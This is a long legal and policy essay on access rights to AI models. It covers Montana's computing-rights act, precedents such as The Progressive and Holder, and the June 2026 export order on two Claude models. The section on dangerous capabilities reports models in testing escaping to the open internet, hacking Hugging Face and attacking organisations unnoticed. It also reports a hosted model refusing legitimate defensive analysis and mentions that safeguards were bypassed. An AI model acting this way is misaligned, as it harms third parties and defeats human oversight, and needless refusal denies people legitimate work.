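4. **Lawful purpose.** Keeping records of bees is lawful. The agency might say that running Larch no longer is, but then every ban would exempt itself from the Act. A court should look at what she uses the model for.
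5. **Infringement of property and free expression.** On the broad reading, she need not prove this separately. On the narrow one she has lost some use of her computer, but she would struggle to show that private notes about hives are expression.
6. **Compelling interest.** Protecting hospitals from cyberattacks is not among the four examples, but a court would almost certainly accept it.
7. **Necessity and narrow tailoring.** The agency would probably lose here. An attacker in Idaho could still run Larch and reach Montana's hospitals over the internet, so the ban would prevent few attacks. The agency would also have to explain why it could not punish break-ins and help hospitals repair the flaws.

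The beekeeper would have a much weaker case if the legislature had passed the ban itself. Appleseed AI presents the Act as a limit on the legislature, and the Act's definition of government action includes laws. But an ordinary statute cannot stop a later legislature from changing it, and courts generally give priority to a newer, more specific law. She would have to persuade the court that Montana's constitution protects home computing. The legislature's finding that it does might help her, but judges decide for themselves what the constitution means.

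Montana's lawmakers are willing to restrict software when they distrust its origin. In the same session, they passed another Zolnikov bill, which barred medical and research facilities from using genetic sequencing software from hostile nations such as China.

If a federal agency banned Larch, the Act would not help the beekeeper. Its definition of a government entity includes only state and local bodies, and federal law would prevail in any conflict. She would need a claim under the US Constitution or a federal statute. For the same reasons, Montanans could not have used the Act to regain access to the two Claude models that went offline after the federal export order in June 2026.

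The Act does not bind private companies either. If she used a hosted model, the provider could close her account or withdraw the model without showing a compelling interest. Even with Larch on her own computer, she would have to follow its licence. If the licence allowed only non-commercial use and she ran the model for her honey business, the developer might sue her for copyright infringement. The Act expressly preserves intellectual property rights, so it would give her no defence.

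## The case for limiting access to dangerous capabilities

The beekeeper in Billings harms nobody with Larch, but someone else could use the same file to shut down a hospital's network, and the patients have rights too. People who want to limit access to the most capable models begin their argument with those rights. They also argue that a capable model gives attackers skills they used to lack, that nobody can recall weights once they are public, and that defenders need time with a stronger model before attackers get it.

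### The rights of possible victims

Human-rights law protects life and personal security as well as expression. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, that a criminal poses a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life. A government that let anyone download a model like Larch might not breach that duty, since nobody could name the victims in advance. But a government that limited the model could cite the patients' right to life when a court considered whether the limit was proportionate.

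The Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that Americans generally have no constitutional right to government protection from private violence. Their safety is still a government interest, and few judges would deny that preventing deaths is a compelling one. The government then has to show that limiting access to a model is a suitable way to prevent deaths.

Victims' rights alone cannot settle whether to limit access to an AI model. People also kill each other with cars and kitchen knives, and governments let almost any adult own both. Advocates of limits therefore need to explain why an AI model is more dangerous than most tools.

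### Attackers without skill

The first argument for limiting access is that AI removes defenders' advantage in numbers over criminals. Most people who are good at computer security would rather do legal work, so defenders used to greatly outnumber skilled attackers. Zvi argues that with AI, a criminal with money can pay to run more copies of a model instead of recruiting experts.

Suppose ten million people download a model, and ten of them want to shut down a hospital's network. If only one person in a hundred has the skill to do it, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the ten can. If the model supplies the skill, all ten can try.

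AI companies say their models are developing dangerous capabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company's Claude Mythos Preview revealed "very real risks to cybersecurity", with the potential to disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, so it benefits if its products sound powerful and people distrust free alternatives.

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 are harder to dismiss as marketing. During testing, an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a website where people publish open-weight models. Anthropic then reported that its models had got onto the open internet and attacked three organisations. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), neither company noticed the attacks until days or weeks later. The models could evidently attack real systems without an expert directing them.

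*It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) argues for regulating how companies develop and test their models, citing incidents that include attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States. The public had no access to the models involved, so a limit on who may use a released model would not have prevented the attacks.

The public evidence on biology is thinner. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) listed biological misuse among the concerns that new AI systems' abilities were beginning to raise. This falls well short of showing that a model has enabled someone to make a weapon. An attacker would also need a laboratory, materials and practice in handling them, which a model's written advice does not supply. But an engineered disease could spread far beyond its first victims, so even a small increase in the number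 of people able to make one would matter.

Some critics of restrictions agree that these risks are real. Dean Ball, a former White House official who favors wide access to frontier AI, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the use of AI for bioweapons research was "a real threat model, obviously".

### Weights that nobody can recall

A company can block criminals from using a model it hosts, but not from using copies of published weights. Before publishing a model, developers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but Zvi points out that users can remove such restrictions easily and cheaply.

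A government can lift a ban a few months later if the model turns out to be harmless, but it cannot get back the copies of a released model that turns out to be dangerous. When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, this is a good reason to test it before anyone publishes the weights.

Waiting also causes losses that nobody can undo, though. Researchers and small companies lose months of work, and some software flaws that the model would have found stay unfixed. The argument from irreversibility is much weaker once people can download an equally capable model elsewhere, because holding back another one protects almost nobody. Open models trail the best hosted ones by only some months, so limiting access mostly delays the spread of dangerous capabilities.

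Otto, who keeps his memory on his laptop, and a criminal both benefit from the developer's lack of control. The developer cannot change the file to protect Otto without also protecting the criminal.

### Time for defenders

Advocates want to limit access so that defenders have time to repair software. If a model found a flaw in a program that runs hospital scanners, the manufacturer might need two weeks to write a repair, and hospitals might need another month to install it without interrupting treatment. An attacker who got the same model on the same day might need only an afternoon to exploit the flaw. Zvi argues that giving good and bad people equally strong models won't keep everyone safe, because attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish the repairs.

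Leicht's *Cut Off* describes how a company can stage the release of a model with dangerous capabilities. The company first gives the model to defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so that they can fix the flaws they find. It then gives access to customers it reasonably trusts not to use the model for crime. Everyone else may have to wait until the model is no longer among the best. Leicht adds that the US government has begun to consider making this voluntary practice a general rule.

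Some people expect AI to favour defenders in the long run, because developers can use it to find and fix flaws before releasing a program. Zvi doubts this, partly because attackers can concentrate on one target while a hospital has to protect everything. Even if the optimists are right, old software will remain in use for years, and defenders will have to protect it in the meantime.

Limits can also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face responded to the attack on its systems, it asked a hosted American model to analyse the data, but the model classified the request as attempted hacking and refused. Hugging Face then successfully analysed the data with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. A staged release helps defenders who get early access, but they may not include a volunteer who maintains a small program that thousands of hospitals use.

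### *United States v. The Progressive*

The closest American precedent for stopping a publication because it might help others build a weapon is the government's lawsuit against *The Progressive* magazine. Early in 1979, a freelance writer, Howard Morland, finished an article for the magazine explaining how the hydrogen bomb works. He and his editor thought government secrecy kept citizens from having informed opinions about nuclear weapons. The magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department offered to help rewrite the parts it considered secret, and when the magazine refused, the government sued.

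In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Robert Warren, a federal trial judge in Wisconsin, barred *The Progressive* magazine from publishing the technical parts of Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb while the case continued. He knew of no earlier order like it in American history. Morland had worked without access to secret documents, but Warren found that the article contained key concepts that were not public.

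Warren did not think readers could use the article as a construction manual, since building a hydrogen bomb requires large factories and many scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner. The magazine answered that other countries would eventually get the bomb anyway. Warren replied that a delay can matter a great deal with weapons of mass destruction.

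He then reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing it might help to cause a nuclear war. He called this difference a "disparity of risk" and gave priority to the right to life, because one cannot enjoy free speech "unless one first enjoys the freedom to live".

The same reasoning applies better to some AI models than to Morland's article. A reader of the article needed an industry to build the bomb, whereas someone with a model that can carry out cyberattacks needs only a computer. In the case over the article, the Federation of American Scientists also warned the court that recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish.

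*The Progressive* is a weak precedent, however. It was a trial judge's preliminary order, which binds no other court, and no appeals court ruled on whether it was right. Other newspapers published the secret information, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The injunction delayed Morland's article by several months but did not keep the information secret.

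Warren also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which defines the secret data and forbids people to disclose it if they have reason to believe that doing so will injure the United States. He called the statute a vital difference from the Pentagon Papers case, but added that he could have issued the order without it. A government trying to stop a model's publication would have a better chance with an equally specific statute than with a general appeal to national security.

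The comparison of risks also needs limits. Almost any restriction looks justified if a judge only has to imagine a large enough disaster, however unlikely. Warren at least had sworn statements from weapons scientists about a particular article. A court applying his reasoning to AI should ask for comparable evidence about a particular model, including how much the model adds to what people can already do.

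### *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*

The government has a stronger precedent in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a U.S. Supreme Court case about the ban on material support for foreign terrorist organisations. The plaintiffs wanted to teach the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, how to settle disputes under international law and petition the United Nations. The Court ruled six to three that Congress could forbid this teaching.

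The government had argued that the ban regulated conduct, so only the *O'Brien* test should apply. Chief Justice John Roberts disagreed, because whether the plaintiffs broke the law depended on what they told the PKK: they could share general knowledge but not teach a "specific skill". He applied "a more demanding standard" without naming it, and the Court later classified the case as a strict scrutiny case in *Paxton*. A rule that let a chatbot explain what a computer virus is, but not how to write one that works, would make a similar distinction.

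Roberts then accepted the government's account of the facts. Congress had found that any contribution to a terrorist group helps it commit violence, and a State Department official swore that such groups do not keep their peaceful and violent work apart. Roberts wrote that a government acting to prevent attacks need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle". That reasoning would help a government defend a limit on a model that nobody has yet used in a major attack. But Roberts also said that judges do not defer to the government on what the First Amendment means.

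Dissenting in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, Justice Stephen Breyer objected that the government had no specific evidence that lessons in peaceful petitioning would help anyone commit violence. But even he contrasted such lessons with money, food and "computer training", which a group can divert to other ends (extracts in Gillman, Graber and Whittington). All nine justices would easily have upheld a ban on teaching a terrorist group to use an AI model for hacking.

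A general ban on publishing weights would be broader than the law in that case. Roberts stressed that the law covered only support given to listed foreign groups or coordinated with them, and that it left independent advocacy alone. He expressly declined to suggest that a ban on independent speech would be constitutional, even if the speech helped terrorists, or that Congress could extend the same ban to domestic groups. Someone who posts a model publicly, without contacting any such group, is much more like an independent speaker. The decision binds every American court, but it helps the government more in defending its factual judgments than in defending a ban this broad.

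### If courts protected every use of a model

Zvi also warned, in his reply to Byrne, that a sweeping victory for users could leave them worse off. If the Supreme Court protected every use of a language model, he expects the government would restrict training instead. If a dangerous model already existed, he thinks the government would try to keep it from anyone it could not control, or take away people's ability to run it. He says he does not endorse this response.

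This displacement argument rests on the plausible view that officials who fear an attack will still fear one after losing a lawsuit. The controls still available to them may be much broader.

A commenter on Zvi's post objected that judges should interpret the Constitution and leave its bad consequences to be fixed by legislation or amendment. That is right about judges, but campaigners are free to consider the consequences of what they ask for.

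His scenario also depends on an extreme ruling that protects every use of AI as expression. Speech integral to a crime is unprotected, so even judges who treated most AI use as expression could let the state punish hacking. A court that protected every use might also reject some of the substitute controls. For example, a developer could challenge a ban on training by citing the Seventh Circuit's decision on recording the police.

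The encryption dispute of the 1990s offers some evidence against displacement. After the *Bernstein* panel ruled against the licensing system, the government relaxed its rules and did not try to stop people from writing encryption programs. But it also faced commercial pressure to relax them, and officials may fear a model that can attack hospitals more than they feared secret messages.

### Ball's case for wide access

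Ball believes that strong user rights are compatible with some AI regulation. He would regulate frontier companies as organisations rather than individual models or their users, so a user would not need permission to ask a model a question. In a June 2026 essay, he proposed starting from existing state laws and the companies' own safety frameworks. Private auditors would check that a company followed its framework, and the government would supervise the auditors.

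According to Zvi's summary, Ball considers restricted access to frontier AI fundamentally incompatible with a democratic republic. His premise is that sovereignty in America belongs to the people, and he calls the First Amendment "a wild leap of faith" in them. If officials choose who may use the most powerful tools for thinking and working, the public depends on those officials. Ball also thinks developers can learn to make the models safe only by releasing them widely, with overly cautious safeguards at first, and then adjusting.

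Ball also makes an economic argument, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. He says that companies recover much of a frontier model's cost in its first few months on the market, so every week of delay hurts them. He doubts that anyone would build $100 billion data centres to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access". This is a serious cost, but investors' profits cannot outweigh a real danger to patients' lives.

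Ball has since joined OpenAI, which earns more when more people are allowed to use its models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports his view that companies will increasingly make the most important decisions before any public release, when rules triggered by release do not yet apply. The summer's attacks support this view, since they came from models still in testing.

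Ball's claim about democracy is too strong as a general rule. Democracies keep explosives and dangerous viruses from most people and remain democracies, and giving hospitals access two months early would not end self-government. The claim becomes much more convincing if a short delay turns into a permanent list of approved users. Zvi agrees with most of Ball's analysis but thinks some restriction of the most advanced systems is inevitable.

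Rules on companies also give less protection to people who run their own models than Ball's language suggests. If an auditor concludes that a company cannot safely publish a model's weights, home users never get them, even though no rule mentions home users. Once a company has published the weights, a rule that binds only the company cannot stop someone else from removing the safeguards and posting a new version.

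### Concentration of power

Limits on access may also create a danger by giving a few people far more power than everyone else. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argued early on that anyone with the full version of a powerful model has a great advantage over people who can use it only through a restricted service. A company or an agency with the full version could use it for surveillance or persuasion, while the public would have only a weaker tool to defend itself. The state can threaten people's lives and security too, so the rights of possible victims also count against giving it a monopoly.

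Critics have extended the objection to private companies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) calls a world dominated by a few firms' frontier models "authoritarian in structure", whatever the firms intend. Users of hosted models cannot easily leave because they cannot take what the provider has learned about them to a competitor.

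Government licensing could add political control. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that critics fear the administration would use a licensing system for censorship. An independent regulator would be one safeguard, but in June the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss the heads of such agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. A commission that licensed AI training would probably answer to the president, so a company that had offended the White House would have reason to worry about its application.

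Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, takes the danger of concentrated power as seriously as these critics do. He expects that once there is superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, people will keep their civil liberties only if whoever controls it allows them to. He considers giving everyone a personal AI to protect their interests, but warns that spreading powerful AI widely increases the risk of catastrophe from competition. He would prefer to pause frontier AI development, which would prevent both dangers while the pause lasted.

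Personal AI would not make people equally powerful. A schoolteacher may be able to run one copy of an open-weight model, while a government or large company can run a million copies of the same model. The teacher still gains some independence, including a way to check what officials and companies say, but the balance of power depends on who owns the chips as well as who has the weights.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons, and he does not want openness at all costs. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete with the leading companies. The commons would let more people work at the frontier, but someone would still have to decide who could join and which models it could publish.

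### Punishing misuse instead

People who defend a right to use AI would rather punish misuse than restrict access. In *De Jonge v. Oregon* (1937), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had helped to run a peaceful Communist Party meeting. It reasoned that the state could prosecute people for crimes they had committed elsewhere, but could not treat taking part in a lawful meeting as a crime. Breyer quoted this reasoning in his dissent.

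If ten million people download a model and ten of them want to attack a hospital, a ban on the model restricts all ten million, including those who use it to sort letters or learn French, while a law against attacking hospitals restricts only the ten. For fraud, harassment and most other crimes, this is a good reason to prosecute the offender rather than restrict the tool, as governments do with telephones.

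Prosecution works less well when the police cannot find the attacker or he lives in a country that will not extradite him, and it comes too late to help anyone the attack has killed. A legislature could accept the risk of relying on prosecution for a model that makes fraud a little easier, but not for one that could help somebody start an epidemic.

A ban on possession works only if attackers obey it. Anyone willing to attack a hospital would probably be willing to keep an illegal copy of a model, while most other users would delete theirs. The government can avoid this problem only by acting before anyone publishes the model's weights, while attackers still have no copy to find.

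## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government cut off everyone's access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by writing to Anthropic. An order to one company was enough because Anthropic has never published either model's weights. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models, but Anthropic's American customers lost access too.

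### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards so the public could use it, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, 2026). A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's staff in the United States.

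Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, as Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that day but kept its other models online.

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, came back first, presumably because the government knew who would use it.

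On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his post). Fable 5 became available again the next day.

### What the government and Anthropic said

Lutnick wrote that he feared the models might reach military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern. He did not describe the evidence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who gave the fullest account from the government's side. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused because it put keeping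 its consumer model on sale ahead of safety, and that officials imposed the order only after running out of alternatives.

Anthropic replied on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It agreed that somebody had reported a way around the safeguards but called it narrow. It wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the software flaws involved were minor ones that other public models could also find. At the end of June, after reviewing the report with the government and with Amazon, whose researchers had written it, Anthropic repeated that other models could find the flaws and named the weaker models it had tested, including Kimi K2.7, from China.

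Anthropic and the government disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act and how serious the problem was. Anthropic does not answer the charge of refusal in either of its statements. It has given more detail than the government about the seriousness of the problem, and it reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, considered its safeguards "extraordinarily strong" both before and after the fix.

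Jeffrey Kessler runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. In July he told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", as S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department, CAISI, assesses models. Both sides therefore rely on the same testers, and the public knows the testers' view of the safeguards only from Anthropic.

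### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first publishing a rule and inviting comments. The Commerce Department regularly sends these letters to American chip companies about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). No earlier order had covered every foreigner.

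Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds cited in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the models' reported abilities give some basis for concern about that risk, but they know of no precedent for using the regulation against people from every country.

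Both grounds also require an export, and Anthropic had not sent the models anywhere, so the government had to treat access to a model as an export of it. The deemed export rule covers only a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States.

Suppose a Canadian student in Boston asks Fable 5 why her program keeps crashing. A server receives her question and sends back a few paragraphs, but she never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it "a considerable stretch" to call this a release of the model. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

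BIS also concluded in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein and lawyers at Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency already has.

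The government could reply that a model's answers do reveal something about the model. In distillation, a developer asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares the answers to object code, which the deemed export rule does not cover even though a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay concludes that the mere possibility of distillation should not make every answer a release. This argument is convincing for the student with the crashing program and less convincing for a laboratory that sends millions of questions, but the government could have written an order about such laboratories.

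Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answer might be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items. An explanation of a crash would not qualify, but working instructions for using such a tool might. This theory could support an order covering particular kinds of answers, but Lutnick's letter named two whole models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help anyone make.

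The deemed export rule fits the weights much better. An Indian engineer who works directly with the weights in Anthropic's California office receives the technology itself. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein points out that they included some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards.

### Published software and the Berman Amendment

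To protect the free exchange of information, export law excludes published software from its regulations. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this exception "a plausible out" for Anthropic because so many people were using Fable 5. But software counts as published only if the public can get it and share it without restriction. Fable 5's users received only its answers and no copy of the model, and Mythos 5 was never open to the public, so the exception fits an open-weight model much better.

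Anthropic still has a useful argument in the alternative. If letting people question Fable 5 discloses its technology, Anthropic had already disclosed it to the whole public on 9 June, three days before the order. If it does not, there was no release to license. The government would probably answer that disclosure is not the same as publication, because a person can learn something about a program without being free to distribute it.

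The other exception, the Berman Amendment of 1988, limits a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). IEEPA lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency and is the basis for most Treasury sanctions. The amendment bars the president from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", such as books, films and artworks. In 2020 two federal trial judges relied on the amendment when they blocked orders against TikTok.

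An answer from Fable 5 about the French Revolution looks a good deal like informational material, while an agent that edits files and runs programs looks much less like it. But Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act, which has no clause protecting informational material. Congress has therefore given the same answer more protection under one national security statute than under another, and an administration can choose the statute that suits it.

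### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, had built its platform on Fable 5. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June, the company sued in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order and suspend it while the case proceeds, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). In its complaint, it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company that loses ground in such a fast-moving field cannot win it back.

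Legion had to show that the government, not Anthropic, had cut off its access. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion wrote that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and "took no independent action to restrict Legion’s access". Legion also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud.

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion relied on the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies must act. It lists no First Amendment claim. Legion's closest argument to one was that Fable 5 was informational material under the Berman Amendment.

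Courts prefer to avoid constitutional questions when a statute can settle the case, and Legion could have won on its statutory claims without persuading anyone that a model's output is speech. But Lutnick had not invoked IEEPA, so the government would have denied that the Berman Amendment applied. Congress also exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on court review. Legion would probably have had to show that Lutnick had plainly exceeded his powers, which is harder than showing that he had acted unreasonably.

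No judge ruled on these issues. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Anthropic, the company most directly bound by the order, negotiated instead of suing.

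### EFF's argument from the encryption cases

EFF, which had represented Bernstein in the 1990s, argued in June that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old limits on encryption. It relied on the principle that "code is speech" and said that free expression requires access to tools such as language models. It also objected that the government had acted without clear and fair standards. EFF accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules if they are "rational and evenhanded".

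The claim that code is speech is the weaker part of this argument because Bernstein wanted to publish his program, while Anthropic wanted to keep its program secret and sell the answers. The objection about standards applies much better to the order.

| Feature | Encryption licensing in the 1990s | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covered | Encryption software in general, with some exceptions | Two named models |
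| Who needed a licence | Anyone who wanted to export the software | Anthropic |
| How people could learn of it | Published regulations | A private letter that reached the press |
| Standard | "National security and foreign policy interests", under the 1996 rules | An "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence, with no published test for when the risk had passed |
| Duration | In force for years | "Until further notice", in practice 18 days |
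| Court review | Congress barred review of what was on the Munitions List | Congress ruled out most challenges under the Administrative Procedure Act |
| Exception for publication | Printed source code | Published software, which a hosted model probably is not |
| Effect on Americans at home | They could give each other programs but not post them online | They lost both models |

In June 2026 another AI company had no way of knowing which abilities would bring it a similar letter, whereas a programmer in 1994 could read the Munitions List and guess whether a program was on it. The panel in *Bernstein* objected to the officials' almost unlimited discretion, and Lutnick had at least as much. But the panel reached that objection only after finding that the licensing rules were closely connected to expression. A court would have to find the same about selling access to a model before applying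 the objection to the June order.

Because Anthropic hosts the models, the order in Lutnick's letter cut off people who were in the middle of using them, whereas the encryption export rules could never remove a cipher from a programmer's disk.

A control on a hosted model is also more effective than the one on Karn's disk. Karn could complain that the ciphers on his disk were already in foreign bookshops, while people abroad could get Fable 5 only through Anthropic. But if Anthropic's tests are right, Karn's complaint applies here too, because foreigners could find the same software flaws with a Chinese model that the order did not cover.

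Hosting also weakens the case for a sudden and total ban. Nobody can recall published weights, but the provider of a hosted model can watch for misuse, close accounts and fix the safeguards while the model stays in service. Anthropic ended this dispute by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

### The Americans who lost access

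The order did not bar American citizens from using either model. Lutnick gave Anthropic no time to find an alternative to shutting them out, though the government could say the company chose to do so. With more time, Anthropic would still have had to demand proof of status from every user to serve only Americans and permanent residents. An order about foreigners can therefore require citizens to identify themselves before asking even an embarrassing medical question.

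An American user who sued under the First Amendment would claim a right to receive the model's answers. A judge would most likely follow the *TikTok* case, assume that the First Amendment applied and use intermediate scrutiny, because Lutnick showed no interest in what people discussed with the models. The government would point out that older Claude models and all competing models remained available. The user would reply that officials could have required the repair without first taking the model away from everyone. If the danger was as grave as Sacks described, the government would probably win. But if other models could do the same things just as easily, the order achieved little, and a court that examined the evidence closely might not accept the burden on so many users.

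The student in Boston has free-speech rights, since the Supreme Court accepted in 1945 that these extend to foreigners living in the country. Foreign users abroad have none under American law. They included the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models when it lost access to them.

The settlement also affected what users can read. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). If officials required the stricter filter before lifting the order, they restricted users through a private company, and the *Vullo* decision on coercion is relevant. Anthropic describes only a cybersecurity fix, which the government could defend fairly easily. A demand for "alignment" that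 extended to political subjects would be much more serious.

### Whether the order was retaliation

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. On 18 June, EFF and four other groups filed a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in Anthropic's lawsuit over that designation. EFF calls the designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public stance. It suspects that the export order may have been another punishment, but allows that the order may have been "simply a misguided security measure".

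Some evidence supports the suspicion. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release only days earlier.

Other facts suggest that the order was not meant to punish Anthropic. The original warning came from Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and had no reason to want it punished. The government dropped the order within three weeks, once Anthropic had repaired the safeguards. By late June, OpenAI was also limiting the release of new models at the government's request. This evidence does not establish a motive to punish, and only a court with access to the officials' records could settle the question. In the dispute over the designation itself, a trial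 court in California found unlawful retaliation in August, but a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September.

### Rights, authority and procedure

One way to sort the objections is to imagine that Congress had already passed a clear law, and that Lutnick had followed it and still suspended Fable 5 for everyone. The law would let the Commerce Department suspend remote access to a dangerous model, but only under published criteria, with reasons, a deadline and a quick hearing before a judge.

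The arguments about exports and releases would no longer apply, because they concern only what Congress has authorised. Most of the questions that two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick on 18 June would no longer apply either. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, reproduces their letter. They asked what standards he had applied, whether he had tested other companies' models in the same way, and whether he had followed the consultation and public notice that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later said that "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

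Anthropic's complaint would largely disappear as well. It has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". War on the Rocks likewise objects that, even if the government was right about the danger, there was no trusted procedure for weighing the evidence.

Users could still object that they had lost answers they had a right to receive, and Anthropic could still object, if it had the evidence, that officials were punishing it for its views. No statute can remove either objection. The users' objection is less certain legally, because no court has held that AI output is speech.

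The lack of standards is harder to classify, because it depends on whether the First Amendment covers access to a model. If it does, a licensing system without clear criteria is itself a violation, as Judge Patel held about encryption. Otherwise, the lack of standards is a matter of administrative law, and perhaps of due process for a company like Legion that loses something it has paid for.

Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a restriction on receiving information must first have a clear basis in law that people can consult beforehand. A private letter that depends on a doubtful reading of "export" might fail that test, as Turkey's order against YouTube did. Whether the letter was legally authorized would then be part of the rights question, although nobody could enforce the Covenant in an American court.

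Uncertainty about its authority gives the government leverage. An executive order of 2 June created a voluntary scheme for developers to give officials access to new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know that BIS can restrict their models if they stay out of the scheme. Because Legion's case ended without a ruling, a company that does not want to join cannot tell whether such a restriction would be lawful.

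## Proposals to ban Chinese open-weight models

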